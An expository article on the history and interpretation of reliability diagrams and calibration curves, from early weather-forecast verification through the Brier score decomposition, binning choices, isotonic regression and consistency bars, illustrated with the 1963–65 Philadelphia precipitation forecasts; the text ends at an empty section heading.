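# Calibration curves and reliability diagrams: their origin in weather forecasting and how to read them

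## What a reliability diagram shows and how weather forecasters came to use it

A reliability diagram is a graph that compares forecast probabilities with how often the events happened. Weather forecasters developed it during the twentieth century to check their rain probabilities, and they still use it. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), for example, includes reliability diagrams for a machine-learned storm forecast. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have also adopted the graph. It is used on forecasting platforms too, which are websites where people assign probabilities to elections, wars or scientific results. There it is usually called a calibration plot.

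A reliability diagram shows calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days. If rain falls on about 30 of them, the forecaster's 30% is well calibrated. If it falls on 50, the stated chance was too low. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) give the general definition in their research review, *Calibration of Probabilities*: a person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the person gave them, for every probability the person uses.

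Each point on the diagram represents a group of forecasts with the same or nearly the same probability. The horizontal axis shows the forecast probability, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis shows the observed relative frequency, which is the share of forecasts in the group whose event happened. If rain fell on 40 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast, that group's point is at 30% on the horizontal axis and 40% on the vertical axis. The diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks perfect agreement, which *On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) calls "perfect reliability". A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than the forecasts implied, and a point below it means the event happened less often. The line that joins the points is the calibration curve.

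Nobody can check a single forecast this way. A dry day after a 70% forecast of rain is no evidence of a mistake, since a forecaster who says 70% expects three dry days in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. A large group of forecasts, however, can reveal errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that if someone gives a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the judgments, even though none of them could be refuted individually.

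The check also needs an event that everybody defines alike. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that a US rain probability refers to at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a particular measuring point during a stated period. In 1968, Winkler and Murphy analysed a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, and found that their calibration depended on the definition of precipitation. The forecasters had made 3,174 forecasts for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods, but it was unclear whether they had meant to count a "trace", an amount below 0.01 inch, as precipitation. With traces counted, the six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated, but the twelve-hour probabilities were too low. With traces left out, the twelve-hour probabilities were very well calibrated, but the six-hour probabilities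 were too high.

### From weights to percentages

According to *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998), some weather forecasts included probabilities or odds more than 200 years ago. Meteorologists had long credited the idea to W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, who in 1906 proposed giving every prediction a number to show the forecaster's confidence in it. Of the 1,951 predictions he checked, those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those with a weight of 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those with a weight of 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%.

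The three rates fall in the right order, so the weights did carry information. But a weight of 4 is not a probability, so we can't tell whether Cooke should have expected a rate higher or lower than 93.8%. On the later reliability diagram, Cooke's rates would give the heights of three points but not their horizontal positions.

Percentages provide the numerical forecasts that a reliability diagram plots. Cleve Hallenbeck of the US Weather Bureau described rain forecasts in percentages in 1920. Wilks considers this perhaps the first description of recognisably modern probability forecasts, which attach a number to a clearly defined future event.

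A way to score such forecasts came thirty years later, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the Weather Bureau, had a practical worry. Many scoring systems tempted forecasters to hedge, that is, to announce whatever would score well when they believed something else. Brier proposed taking the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaging over all forecasts:

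$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - d_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given in forecast $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2. The version above counts only the error in the probability of the event, so it is exactly half as large.

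Hedging does not pay under this rule. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is $p$, but announces $f$, expects a score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

and the only way to make this as small as possible is to announce $f = p$. Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts, in a spell when it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on the original doubled scale. A forecaster who had said 30% on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42, and one who had said 20% every time, 0.44.

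The same paper has a table much like a reliability diagram. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five ranges of probability and gave the share of rainy cases in each: 7% for forecasts below 20%, then 10%, 29% and 40% for the middle ranges, and 50% for forecasts of 80% or more. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but it followed only half of the most confident forecasts. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. The percentages are rough because they come from only 85 cases split into five groups. Brier added that anyone judging the forecasts must also know how often the forecaster used each range.

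### Sorting and labelling

In 1958 Frederick Sanders reported a much bigger collection of 12,635 forecasts, which used probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They answered yes-or-no questions about wind, gusts, temperature, cloud, visibility, precipitation and thunderstorms. Lichtenstein and colleagues later drew curves for several early data sets on one graph and found Sanders's forecasts better calibrated than the rain forecasts that Williams had gathered in Salt Lake City in 1951.

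The fixed scale makes it natural to think of forecasting as two jobs. One is to sort the occasions into groups, so that days on which rain is likely end up together and apart from the days on which it is not. The other is to label each group with a probability. In 1963 Sanders showed that the Brier score splits into two parts that match these jobs. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, sets out the algebra. Let $J$ be the number of different probabilities the forecaster can use and $f_j$ one of them. Let $N_j$ be the number of times the forecaster used $f_j$, and $\bar d_j$ the observed relative frequency of the event on those occasions. $N$ is still the total number of forecasts. Then

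$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j (f_j - \bar d_j)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j\, \bar d_j (1-\bar d_j)$$

This split follows from the identity used to show that hedging is useless, with the group's observed frequency $\bar d_j$ replacing the belief $p$. It is exact when all the forecasts in a group have the same value.

Sanders called the left-hand sum "reliability". Each point on the diagram has the coordinates $f_j$ and $\bar d_j$, so $f_j - \bar d_j$ is its vertical distance from the diagonal. The sum is the average of the squared distances, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. It is zero when every point lies on the diagonal.

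The right-hand sum does not depend on the labels. It is zero when, in each group, the event happens either every time or never, and it is largest when the event happens half the time in every group. Yates gives a deliberately absurd example of perfect sorting, in which an analyst forecasts whether the Dow Jones share index will rise. The analyst uses only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) on days when it does rise and only odd tenths on days when it does not. The forecasts make no sense as probabilities, but anyone who knew the code could use them to predict without error whether the index would rise.

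In an invented example, a forecaster says 20% on 50 days, and it rains on 5 of them. On 50 other days the forecaster says 60%, and it rains on 25. The two points lie at (20%, 10%) and (60%, 50%), each ten percentage points below the diagonal, so the reliability sum is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The sorting sum is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The Brier score is the total of the two, 0.18. If the forecaster had said 10% and 50% instead, the reliability sum would be zero and the sorting sum would still be 0.17.

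Some of that 0.17 is no fault of the forecaster. Rain fell on 30 of the 100 days, and a place where it rains on 30% of days is harder to forecast than a desert. In 1973 Allan Murphy therefore divided Sanders's sorting term in two. Writing $\bar d$ for the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, Murphy's version is

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar d(1-\bar d) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j (f_j - \bar d_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j (\bar d_j - \bar d)^2$$

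The first term, usually called uncertainty, depends only on how often the event happened. The second is Sanders's reliability, unchanged. The third, which is subtracted, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate, and Murphy called it "resolution". In the invented example, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, reliability is 0.01, and resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, because both groups' observed frequencies lie 20 percentage points from the base rate. The total is again 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.18.

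The word "resolution" can confuse readers of the older papers, because Sanders used it for the whole sorting term before Murphy gave it a different meaning. A forecaster wants Sanders's resolution to be small and Murphy's to be large, though both measure the same skill. Yates distinguishes them by attaching the two men's names. Without a name, the word now normally has Murphy's meaning.

Another of Yates's examples shows how much the uncertainty term can matter. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13 and diagnostician B a much worse 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Subtracting the uncertainty term shows that A did 0.04 worse than a constant forecast of the base rate would have done, while B did 0.0175 better.

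### Rain probabilities for the public

The private Travelers Weather Service and the Weather Bureau began testing rain probabilities in the mid-1950s, and the Bureau ran an experiment in Philadelphia from 1963 to 1965. In 1965 the Bureau made the probabilities an official product nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1973) wrote in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* that meteorology was apparently the only field that regularly issued probability forecasts to the public.

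Meteorologists themselves were unsure how literally to take the forecast probabilities. Wilks recounts a 1966 analysis in which Edward Epstein tried to quantify this uncertainty. Before seeing any record of how the forecasts turned out, Epstein judged that when a public forecast gave a 50% chance of rain, the true chance almost certainly lay between 5% and 95% and could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. By his method, a record of ten 50% forecasts with rain after five of them would leave the best estimate at 50% but cut the variance around it nearly in half.

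Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, reported on the first full year of public rain probabilities at 43 stations in the Bureau's Western Region. Dickey urged the staff of each station to draw a "Reliability Graph" from their monthly computer printouts, plotting forecast probability against the observed percentage of rain, so that forecasters could find and remove their own biases. But Dickey noted that reliability made up only a small part of the Brier score, and that most of the rest came from poor resolution, which forecasters could not improve by studying past results. Improving it required closer study of each weather situation, better forecast charts and more knowledge of how local rain depends on the circulation of the air.

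A far larger check covered sites all over the country from April 1967 to March 1968. The Weather Bureau published it in 1969, and Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduced three of its calibration curves, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the period immediately after the forecast, the mean absolute error was 0.03, meaning that stated probabilities and observed frequencies differed by three percentage points on average. For the third period ahead, it was 0.05. The curve for that period looks much worse on the graph, but the stray points at its upper end represent few forecasts, because forecasters seldom gave high probabilities so far in advance.

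These averages make the forecasters look somewhat better calibrated than they were. Dickey had used a similar measure in the Western Region and cautioned that its values were low because so many forecasts were for 10% or less, and that they did not represent the errors at higher probabilities. Still, calibration worsened only slightly at longer range, whereas Dickey had found a year earlier that skill at the western stations fell sharply. For "today", half of those stations had Brier scores at least 44% better than a forecast based on the long-run frequency of rain. The figure was 18% for "tonight" and 8% for "tomorrow". If the western stations were typical, forecasters knew much less about whether it would rain at longer range, and their probabilities mostly reflected that.

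The 1967–68 results were better than most of the earlier ones. Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues that this was because the forecasters had by then spent years working with probabilities, and because the data came from their daily work. Some of the earlier data sets came from experiments or, like Sanders's, dealt with events for which forecasters did not normally give probabilities.

The evidence on temperature forecasts was mixed. In experiments that Murphy and Winkler reported in 1973, two Denver forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. Two colleagues instead gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit. Their probabilities were too high across the whole span they used, according to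 Lichtenstein and colleagues.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, brought the results of the public programme and the experiments together for an audience of statisticians. They concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. The paper's best-known diagram shows the results for "Forecaster B", a Chicago forecaster who gave probabilities of precipitation twelve hours ahead. Yates redrew it beside two imaginary diagrams, one for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, with all the points on the diagonal, and one for a perfectly resolved forecaster, with every point at the very bottom or top because the event never or always happens in each group of forecasts. Forecaster B's points were much nearer to the diagonal than to those extremes. Precipitation occurred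 about as often as this forecaster's probabilities implied, but on many days its probability was neither close to zero nor close to 100%.

### The names, and the question of who drew it first

Dickey's 1967 "Reliability Graph" is an early instance of the name. Yates cites Murphy and Winkler's 1977 paper for "reliability diagram" and the 1977 version of Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's review for "calibration curve", though Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had already used that term in their 1976 report. Psychologists had studied calibration under other names, including "realism of confidence" and "appropriateness of confidence".

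We cannot establish which reliability diagram was drawn first. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) credits Sanders's 1963 article, while *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) credits Murphy and Winkler's 1977 article. The 1977 article cannot contain the first diagram, because Dickey's report mentions reliability graphs for the whole Western Region in a Weather Bureau circular of August 1967.

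## Drawing the diagram: bins, counts and the position of the points

Drawing a reliability diagram requires a list of past forecasts and a record of what happened after each one. The procedure is:

1. Collect the forecasts and their outcomes.
2. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same or nearly the same probability.
3. Compute each group's mean forecast and its observed relative frequency.
4. Plot each group's mean forecast against its observed relative frequency, add the diagonal and join the points.
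5. Show how many forecasts each group contains.

Both numbers in step 3 are simple averages. In the formulas that Tygert (2020) gives in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, adapted here to the notation used above, a group $j$ of $N_j$ forecasts has

$$\bar f_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i \in j} f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar d_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i \in j} d_i$$

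where, as before, $f_i$ is the probability given in forecast $i$ and $d_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0.

### The Philadelphia forecasts

The Weather Bureau's Philadelphia experiment ran from 1 February 1963 to 31 January 1965. Stallard describes in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* how the forecaster on duty gave probabilities of precipitation four times a day for 12-hour periods ahead. Precipitation counted if a measurable amount fell at the city's International Airport. The table below covers the periods from 24 to 36 hours after "map time", the time of the weather map that the forecaster worked from. Two forecasts a day for 731 days make 1,462 forecasts.

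| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Periods with precipitation | Observed relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (average of all below 10%) | 680 | 36 | 5% |
| 10% | 303.5 | 32 | 11% |
| 20% | 196.5 | 49.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 70 | 23.5 | 34% |
| 40% | 55 | 24 | 44% |
| 50% | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| 60% | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| 70% | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 80% | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| 90% | 15 | 12 | 80% |
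| All forecasts (mean 16%) | 1,462 | 261 | 18% |

Some counts end in a half because the forecasters occasionally said 15% or 25%, and Stallard and the office staff split these forecasts equally between the groups on either side. This keeps the table short but makes its labels slightly inexact. The 10% group includes half of the 15% forecasts, so its mean forecast is a little above 10%. The 30% group's mean is a little below 30% because it includes half of the 25% forecasts.

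The diagram has ten points, from (3%, 5%) at the lower left to (90%, 80%) at the upper right. Most lie close to the diagonal. The largest gaps, ten percentage points each, are at 60% and 90%. The calibration curve rises overall but dips twice, between 50% and 60% and between 80% and 90%.

The ten points represent very different amounts of evidence, though they look alike on the page. Nearly half the forecasts belong to the lowest point and only 15 to the highest. One more wet period would raise the highest point by almost seven percentage points and the lowest by about 0.15. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, observe that modern diagrams usually mark every bin with the same dot, so two diagrams can look identical even when their forecasts are distributed quite differently. To avoid this, a diagram can show the counts as numbers beside the points, as a bar chart underneath,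 or by using larger dots for larger groups. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, add consistency bars, which are long where there are few forecasts.

### Where to put each point

When a bin contains forecasts of different probabilities, the correct horizontal position for its point is the mean of those forecasts. Some diagrams use the midpoint of the bin instead, which can show a calibration error that the forecasts don't have.

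Suppose a bin runs from 0% to 10% and contains 100 forecasts of 2% and 10 forecasts of 9%, and the event happens 3 times. The mean forecast is 2.6% and the observed relative frequency is 2.7%, so a point plotted at the mean forecast lies almost on the diagonal. If the point is plotted at the bin's midpoint, 5%, it falls well below the diagonal, and the forecasts look nearly twice as high as they should have been.

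Plotting a group at its midpoint can also hide a difference between the forecasts and what happened. Philadelphia's 680 lowest forecasts averaged 3%, and precipitation followed 5.3% of them. Plotted at the midpoint of 5%, their point would sit almost on the diagonal, hiding the fact that precipitation was more frequent than forecast. Stallard avoided this by using the group's average forecast.

Midpoint labels are common. *Probability Verification*, a web page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that draws reliability diagrams on request, uses bins ten percentage points wide, with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The choice of label matters most in the end bins, where forecasts tend to cluster near 0% or 100%.

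### How many bins, and how wide

The Philadelphia forecasters used so few different probabilities that almost every one could have its own group. According to Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, early studies generally grouped forecasts this way. But a computer model may never give the same probability twice, in which case every group would contain a single forecast and every point would lie at an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Bins avoid this by grouping forecasts whose probabilities fall within the same range.

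Bins need not have equal widths. Stephenson and colleagues mention a seasonal forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that issued its temperature probabilities in seven ranges. The narrowest spanned ten percentage points, and the widest, from 70% to 100%, spanned thirty.

Binning smooths the curve and avoids nearly empty groups, but it discards the differences between forecasts within a bin. As a result, the three parts into which Murphy divided the Brier score no longer add up exactly to the score. Stephenson and colleagues measured the discrepancy on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than that.

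The usual number of bins is ten. Xenopoulos and colleagues trace this to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, and a function for the programming language R listed on RDocumentation still uses ten by default. An example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives some support for numbers of this size. Cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-back data, favoured 14 bins for 5,000 data points.

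No number of bins suits every data set. Merging the ten Philadelphia groups in pairs gives observed frequencies of 7%, 27%, 47%, 56% and 82%. The two dips disappear, and the curve looks more trustworthy. But the 90% group lay ten percentage points below the diagonal and the 80% group four points above it, and their merged point lies only two points below because the differences partly cancel. Both groups are so small that this may be no loss, but merging would cancel the differences in the same way if each group held thousands of forecasts.

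Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, turns this trade-off into a rule for the largest useful number of bins. The number grows with the square of the number of forecasts and with the fourth power of the smallest error that the analyst wants to detect, so detecting errors half as large requires using a sixteenth as many bins. In Kipnis's example, with 5,000 outcomes and an error that swings up and down 50 times across the range, the limit is 303 bins. Far fewer bins would average out the swings, and far more would make them hard to distinguish from noise. The rule is for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, so its numbers do not apply to rain-or-no-rain forecasts. For those, Tygert offers the more practical advice of drawing the diagram with several different numbers of bins and seeing which features persist.

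### Equal widths or equal counts

Bins of equal width are easy to read, but they leave some points with very little data. The main alternative is to give every bin about the same number of forecasts. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, cites evidence that these bins give less biased estimates of calibration error.

Equally filled bins work badly at the sparse end of the scale. Ten such bins for the Philadelphia forecasts would hold about 146 each. The forecasts below 10% would take up more than four and a half bins, while the highest bin would stretch from 50% to 90%. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* uses a compromise for storm probabilities, most of which are also close to zero. It starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them into roughly equally filled ones, but no merged bin may span more than ten percentage points.

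Bins of equal width and equally filled bins can give conflicting results. Xenopoulos and colleagues show one model that looks well calibrated with equally filled bins but poorly calibrated between 50% and 90% with bins of equal width. The discrepancy can be large when forecasters favour round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports such a case for language models that stated their confidence in their answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy differed between the two methods by up to 3.7 percentage points when the models used a scale from 0 to 100, but usually by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 20.

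### Rain at Niamey

Adding or removing one bin can alter the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The forecasts came from a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 52 parallel runs of a weather model. The same 92 forecasts gave three very different diagrams when grouped into 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and one of the diagrams had a sharp upward spike.

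The sample is so small that ten bins hold only about nine forecasts each on average, so moving a boundary past one or two rainy days can shift a point a long way. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that this instability can occur in large data sets too, and that using bins with equal numbers of forecasts does not prevent it. The usual cause is a boundary that falls among several forecasts with the same value.

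In the Philadelphia data, the highest of ten equally filled bins would need 13 of the 24 forecasts of 50% to reach 146 forecasts, and nothing determines which 13. Precipitation followed 13 of the 24. The bin's observed frequency would be 66% if it included all 13 of these wet cases, but 58% if it included the 11 dry cases and two wet ones. A program can keep equal forecasts in the same bin, but then the bins are no longer equally filled.

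An analyst can also use this freedom to choose bins that give a preferred result. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a warning by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that the choice "enables the analyst to fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

### Letting an algorithm choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method, CORP, that chooses the bins automatically. It assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. Among all curves that never fall, it finds the one that best fits the outcomes, using the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. This is called isotonic regression. CORP stands for "consistent", "optimally binned", "reproducible" and "PAV".

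Suppose that forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm works through the outcomes in order of the forecasts. When a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average. The third outcome, 0, follows a 1, so both become 1/2. The fourth outcome, 0, is lower than 1/2, so it joins the pool, and the average drops to 1/3. The fifth outcome, 1, is higher than 1/3 and stays unchanged. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.

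The algorithm has sorted the five forecasts into three bins. On the diagram, the middle bin is a horizontal line at 33%, running from a forecast of 30% to 70%, and sloping lines join it to its neighbours. For the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble at Niamey, the CORP curve is flat at 12.5% for forecasts between about 17% and 38%, and at 48.1% for forecasts between about 40% and 81%.

The algorithm changes little in the Philadelphia table. It pools the 50% and 60% groups, giving both a frequency of 51%, and pools the 80% and 90% groups, giving both 82%. The frequencies of the other six groups already rise in order, so they stay the same.

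With yes-or-no outcomes, the algorithm can produce at most roughly $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ bins from $n$ forecasts. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact maximum in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. For 92 forecasts, it is 19 bins.

Dimitriadis and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no binning yields better corrected forecasts than CORP's if the curve is not allowed to fall. They also compared CORP with ordinary binning on simulated forecasts with a known true curve. CORP came closer to the true curve than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins at every sample size, and closer than equally filled bins whose number grew with the sample. But when the true curve was almost flat, a very small number of bins did slightly better. In theory, equally filled bins work best when their number grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts. That cube root is between four and five for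 Niamey and about eleven for Philadelphia.

More recent work treats isotonic regression as a standard alternative to bins. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends it for its stability, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that it still works when all the forecasts are different. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) lists the method's lack of settings as an advantage, but cautions that the method's performance depends heavily on the true curve never falling.

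The assumption is usually reasonable. Dips are common in real data, and practitioners routinely dismiss them as accidents. But CORP also removes genuine dips, however many forecasts there are. An extreme case is Yates's imaginary analyst, who used even tenths on days when the share index rose and odd tenths on days when it did not. If the analyst used all eleven values equally often, the true curve would alternate between 100% and 0%. CORP would draw a flat line at 50% for all forecasts from 0% to 90%, hiding the fact that the forecasts perfectly distinguished the days when the index rose from the days when it did not.

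*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurers, constructs a milder, more plausible example. Customers whose premium is just above 1,000 have an average claims cost of about 975, compared with about 1,042 for those just below it. A curve that cannot fall would conceal this drop. Anyone who suspects such a reversal should look at an ordinary binned diagram as well.

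The ends of a CORP curve also need careful reading. The algorithm always assigns a frequency of 0% to the lowest forecast if a dry day follows it, and 100% to the highest forecast if a rainy day follows it, even when that forecast is the only one in its bin.

Tygert's alternative uses no bins and does not require a rising curve. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and plots a running total of outcomes minus forecast probabilities, divided by the number of forecasts. The graph climbs where the event happened more often than forecast and descends where it happened less often. A steeper slope means a larger error. For the Philadelphia forecasts, by the end of the 50% group the total before division has climbed to about 33 more wet periods than forecast, and it then falls to 25. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* objects that such running totals are neither intuitive nor easy to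 interpret.

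## Reading the curve: chance, bias, overconfidence and underconfidence

Perfectly calibrated forecasts rarely put every point exactly on the diagonal. If the chance of rain is 60% on each of 70 occasions, the most likely number of wet occasions is 42, but 38 or 46 would not be surprising. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, points out that the diagram alone does not show how far a point can lie from the diagonal and still count as reliable. Readers need to settle that distance before they can interpret the shape of the curve.

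### How far chance can move a point

The consistency bars of Bröcker and Smith show how far the points would stray if every forecast were exactly right. The bars come from a simulation:

1. From the list of $N$ forecasts, draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some forecasts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Generate an outcome for each drawn forecast, using the forecast as the chance of the event. A forecast of 30% produces a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 otherwise.
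3. Sort the drawn forecasts into the original bins and compute each bin's observed relative frequency.
4. Repeat these steps many times.
5. For each bin, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated frequencies. They are the ends of a 90% consistency bar.

The analyst uses the real outcomes only to check whether the observed points lie inside the simulated bars. The code in *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* repeats the simulation 500 times by default and draws 95% bars.

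Redrawing the forecasts lets the number in each bin vary, as it would in another two years of weather. *On the Provision, Reliability, and Use of Hurricane Forecasts on Various Timescales* (Jarman, 2014) describes a simpler version that keeps the number of forecasts and the mean forecast in each bin fixed. The number of events in a bin then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. For $n$ forecasts of probability $p$, the expected number of events is $np$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

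In the Philadelphia table, precipitation followed 35 of the 70 forecasts of 60%, so the point lies ten percentage points below the diagonal. If the forecasts were calibrated, the expected number would be 42, with a standard deviation of 4.1. The 90% bar runs from about 35 to 49 events, which puts the point at the edge of its bar. Calibrated forecasts would be followed by 35 or fewer events about 6% of the time.

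Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the lowest row, even though the row looks much better on the diagram. Its observed frequency of 5.3% is only about two points above the forecast of 3%, but it contains 680 forecasts. If they were calibrated, we would expect about 20 wet periods, with a standard deviation of 4.4. There were 36, which is above the end of the 90% bar at about 28. The probability of 36 or more would be about one in a thousand if the forecasts were calibrated.

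The 3% is a rounded average of all the forecasts below 10%, so the true average could have been nearly 3.5%. That would raise the expected number to 24 and the top of the bar to about 32. The average would have to be about 4% for 36 to fall inside the bar, so rounding weakens the evidence that these forecasts were too low but doesn't remove it.

A point inside its bar is weak evidence of calibration when the bar is long. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a simulated person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In preliminary results, this person's chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test was as high as 50%.

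### Probability paper and the problem of many bars

Bröcker and Smith also proposed a display on what they call probability paper. The horizontal axis still shows the forecast probability, but the vertical axis shows how unusual each observed frequency is. Jarman explains that this is measured as a distance from the consistency bar's median, which is usually very close to the diagonal. A point at either end of its 90% bar lies on a line marked 0.9, and further lines mark 0.99 and 0.999.

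In this display, the 60% point from the Philadelphia data would lie just inside the 0.9 line, and the 3% point would lie much farther out, at about 0.998. On an ordinary diagram, the 60% point looks farther from the diagonal than the 3% point.

With several bars, some points will probably miss by chance even if the forecasts are calibrated. Each point then has a 90% chance of landing inside its 90% bar, but the chance that all 11 points in Jarman's diagram do so is only 31.4% (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314). Bröcker and Smith print such probabilities on a second vertical axis. Three of Jarman's 11 points lie outside their bars, and Jarman calls the forecasts "mostly reliable". That may be generous, because calibrated forecasts would put three or more points outside only about 9% of the time.

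The chance that all ten Philadelphia groups would fall within their limits is 35%. Besides the lowest row, only the 20% row falls outside, with 49.5 wet periods against a limit of about 49, and that row is imprecise anyway because Stallard split the 15% and 25% forecasts. We should expect one near miss in ten groups.

For a 90% chance that all ten points fall inside their bars, each bar has to be roughly a 99% bar. If the average forecast in the lowest row was exactly 3%, its bar would end at about 33, and the point, at 36, would still be outside. If the average was close to 3.5%, the bar would end at about 37 and the point would be just inside.

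### Bars around the diagonal and bars around the point

Some diagrams instead show confidence intervals, which look much like consistency bars. Dimitriadis and colleagues, whose CORP diagrams can have either, explain the difference. A consistency bar shows where the observed frequency would usually fall if the forecasts were calibrated, so it surrounds the diagonal. A confidence interval shows a range of plausible true frequencies given the observed one, so it surrounds the point.

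The reader checks whether a consistency bar contains the point, or whether a confidence interval reaches the diagonal. For the Philadelphia forecasts of 60%, the 90% consistency bar runs from 50% to 70%, and a 90% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the discrepancy is borderline by either check. For the lowest row, the confidence interval is about 4% to 7%, which excludes the forecast of 3%.

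### Forecasts that are wrong together

All these calculations treat the forecasts as independent trials, but weather forecasts often aren't independent. The Philadelphia forecasts were for 24 to 36 hours ahead, and the forecasters made a new one every 12 hours, before they knew how the previous one had turned out. An unexpected storm could spoil two or three forecasts in a row.

Such dependence makes the bars too short, because 70 forecasts with linked outcomes contain less information than 70 independent ones. In an extreme case, the 70 forecasts of 60% might consist of 35 pairs in which both forecasts always have the same outcome. The 90% bar would then stretch from about 46% to 74%, so the observed 50% would be unremarkable.

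*Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) examines the problem for quantities such as wind speed, where the forecast is a whole probability distribution. In its example from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm, the forecast for every hour is the distribution of all the wind speeds measured over about 1,000 hours. This forecast is perfectly calibrated by construction. But windy hours tend to follow one another, and the outcomes' positions within the forecast distribution were positively correlated between hours up to 24 hours apart.

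Their remedy is to estimate the pattern of correlation in the real record, generate many artificial records that are calibrated but have the same kind of correlation, and set the bars from percentiles of the results. In tests on simulated series of 400 forecasts, these bars contained the points of calibrated forecasts at a rate much closer to the intended one than bars that assumed independence did.

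Pinson and colleagues allow that independence may be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no events, because forecasts of the same probability may be spread thinly over the period. That is plausible for Philadelphia's 15 forecasts of 90%, but less so for the 680 lowest forecasts, which make up nearly half the record and must often have come in runs during dry spells. The evidence that those low forecasts were miscalibrated is therefore somewhat weaker than the binomial figure of one in a thousand suggests.

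### Too high or too low throughout

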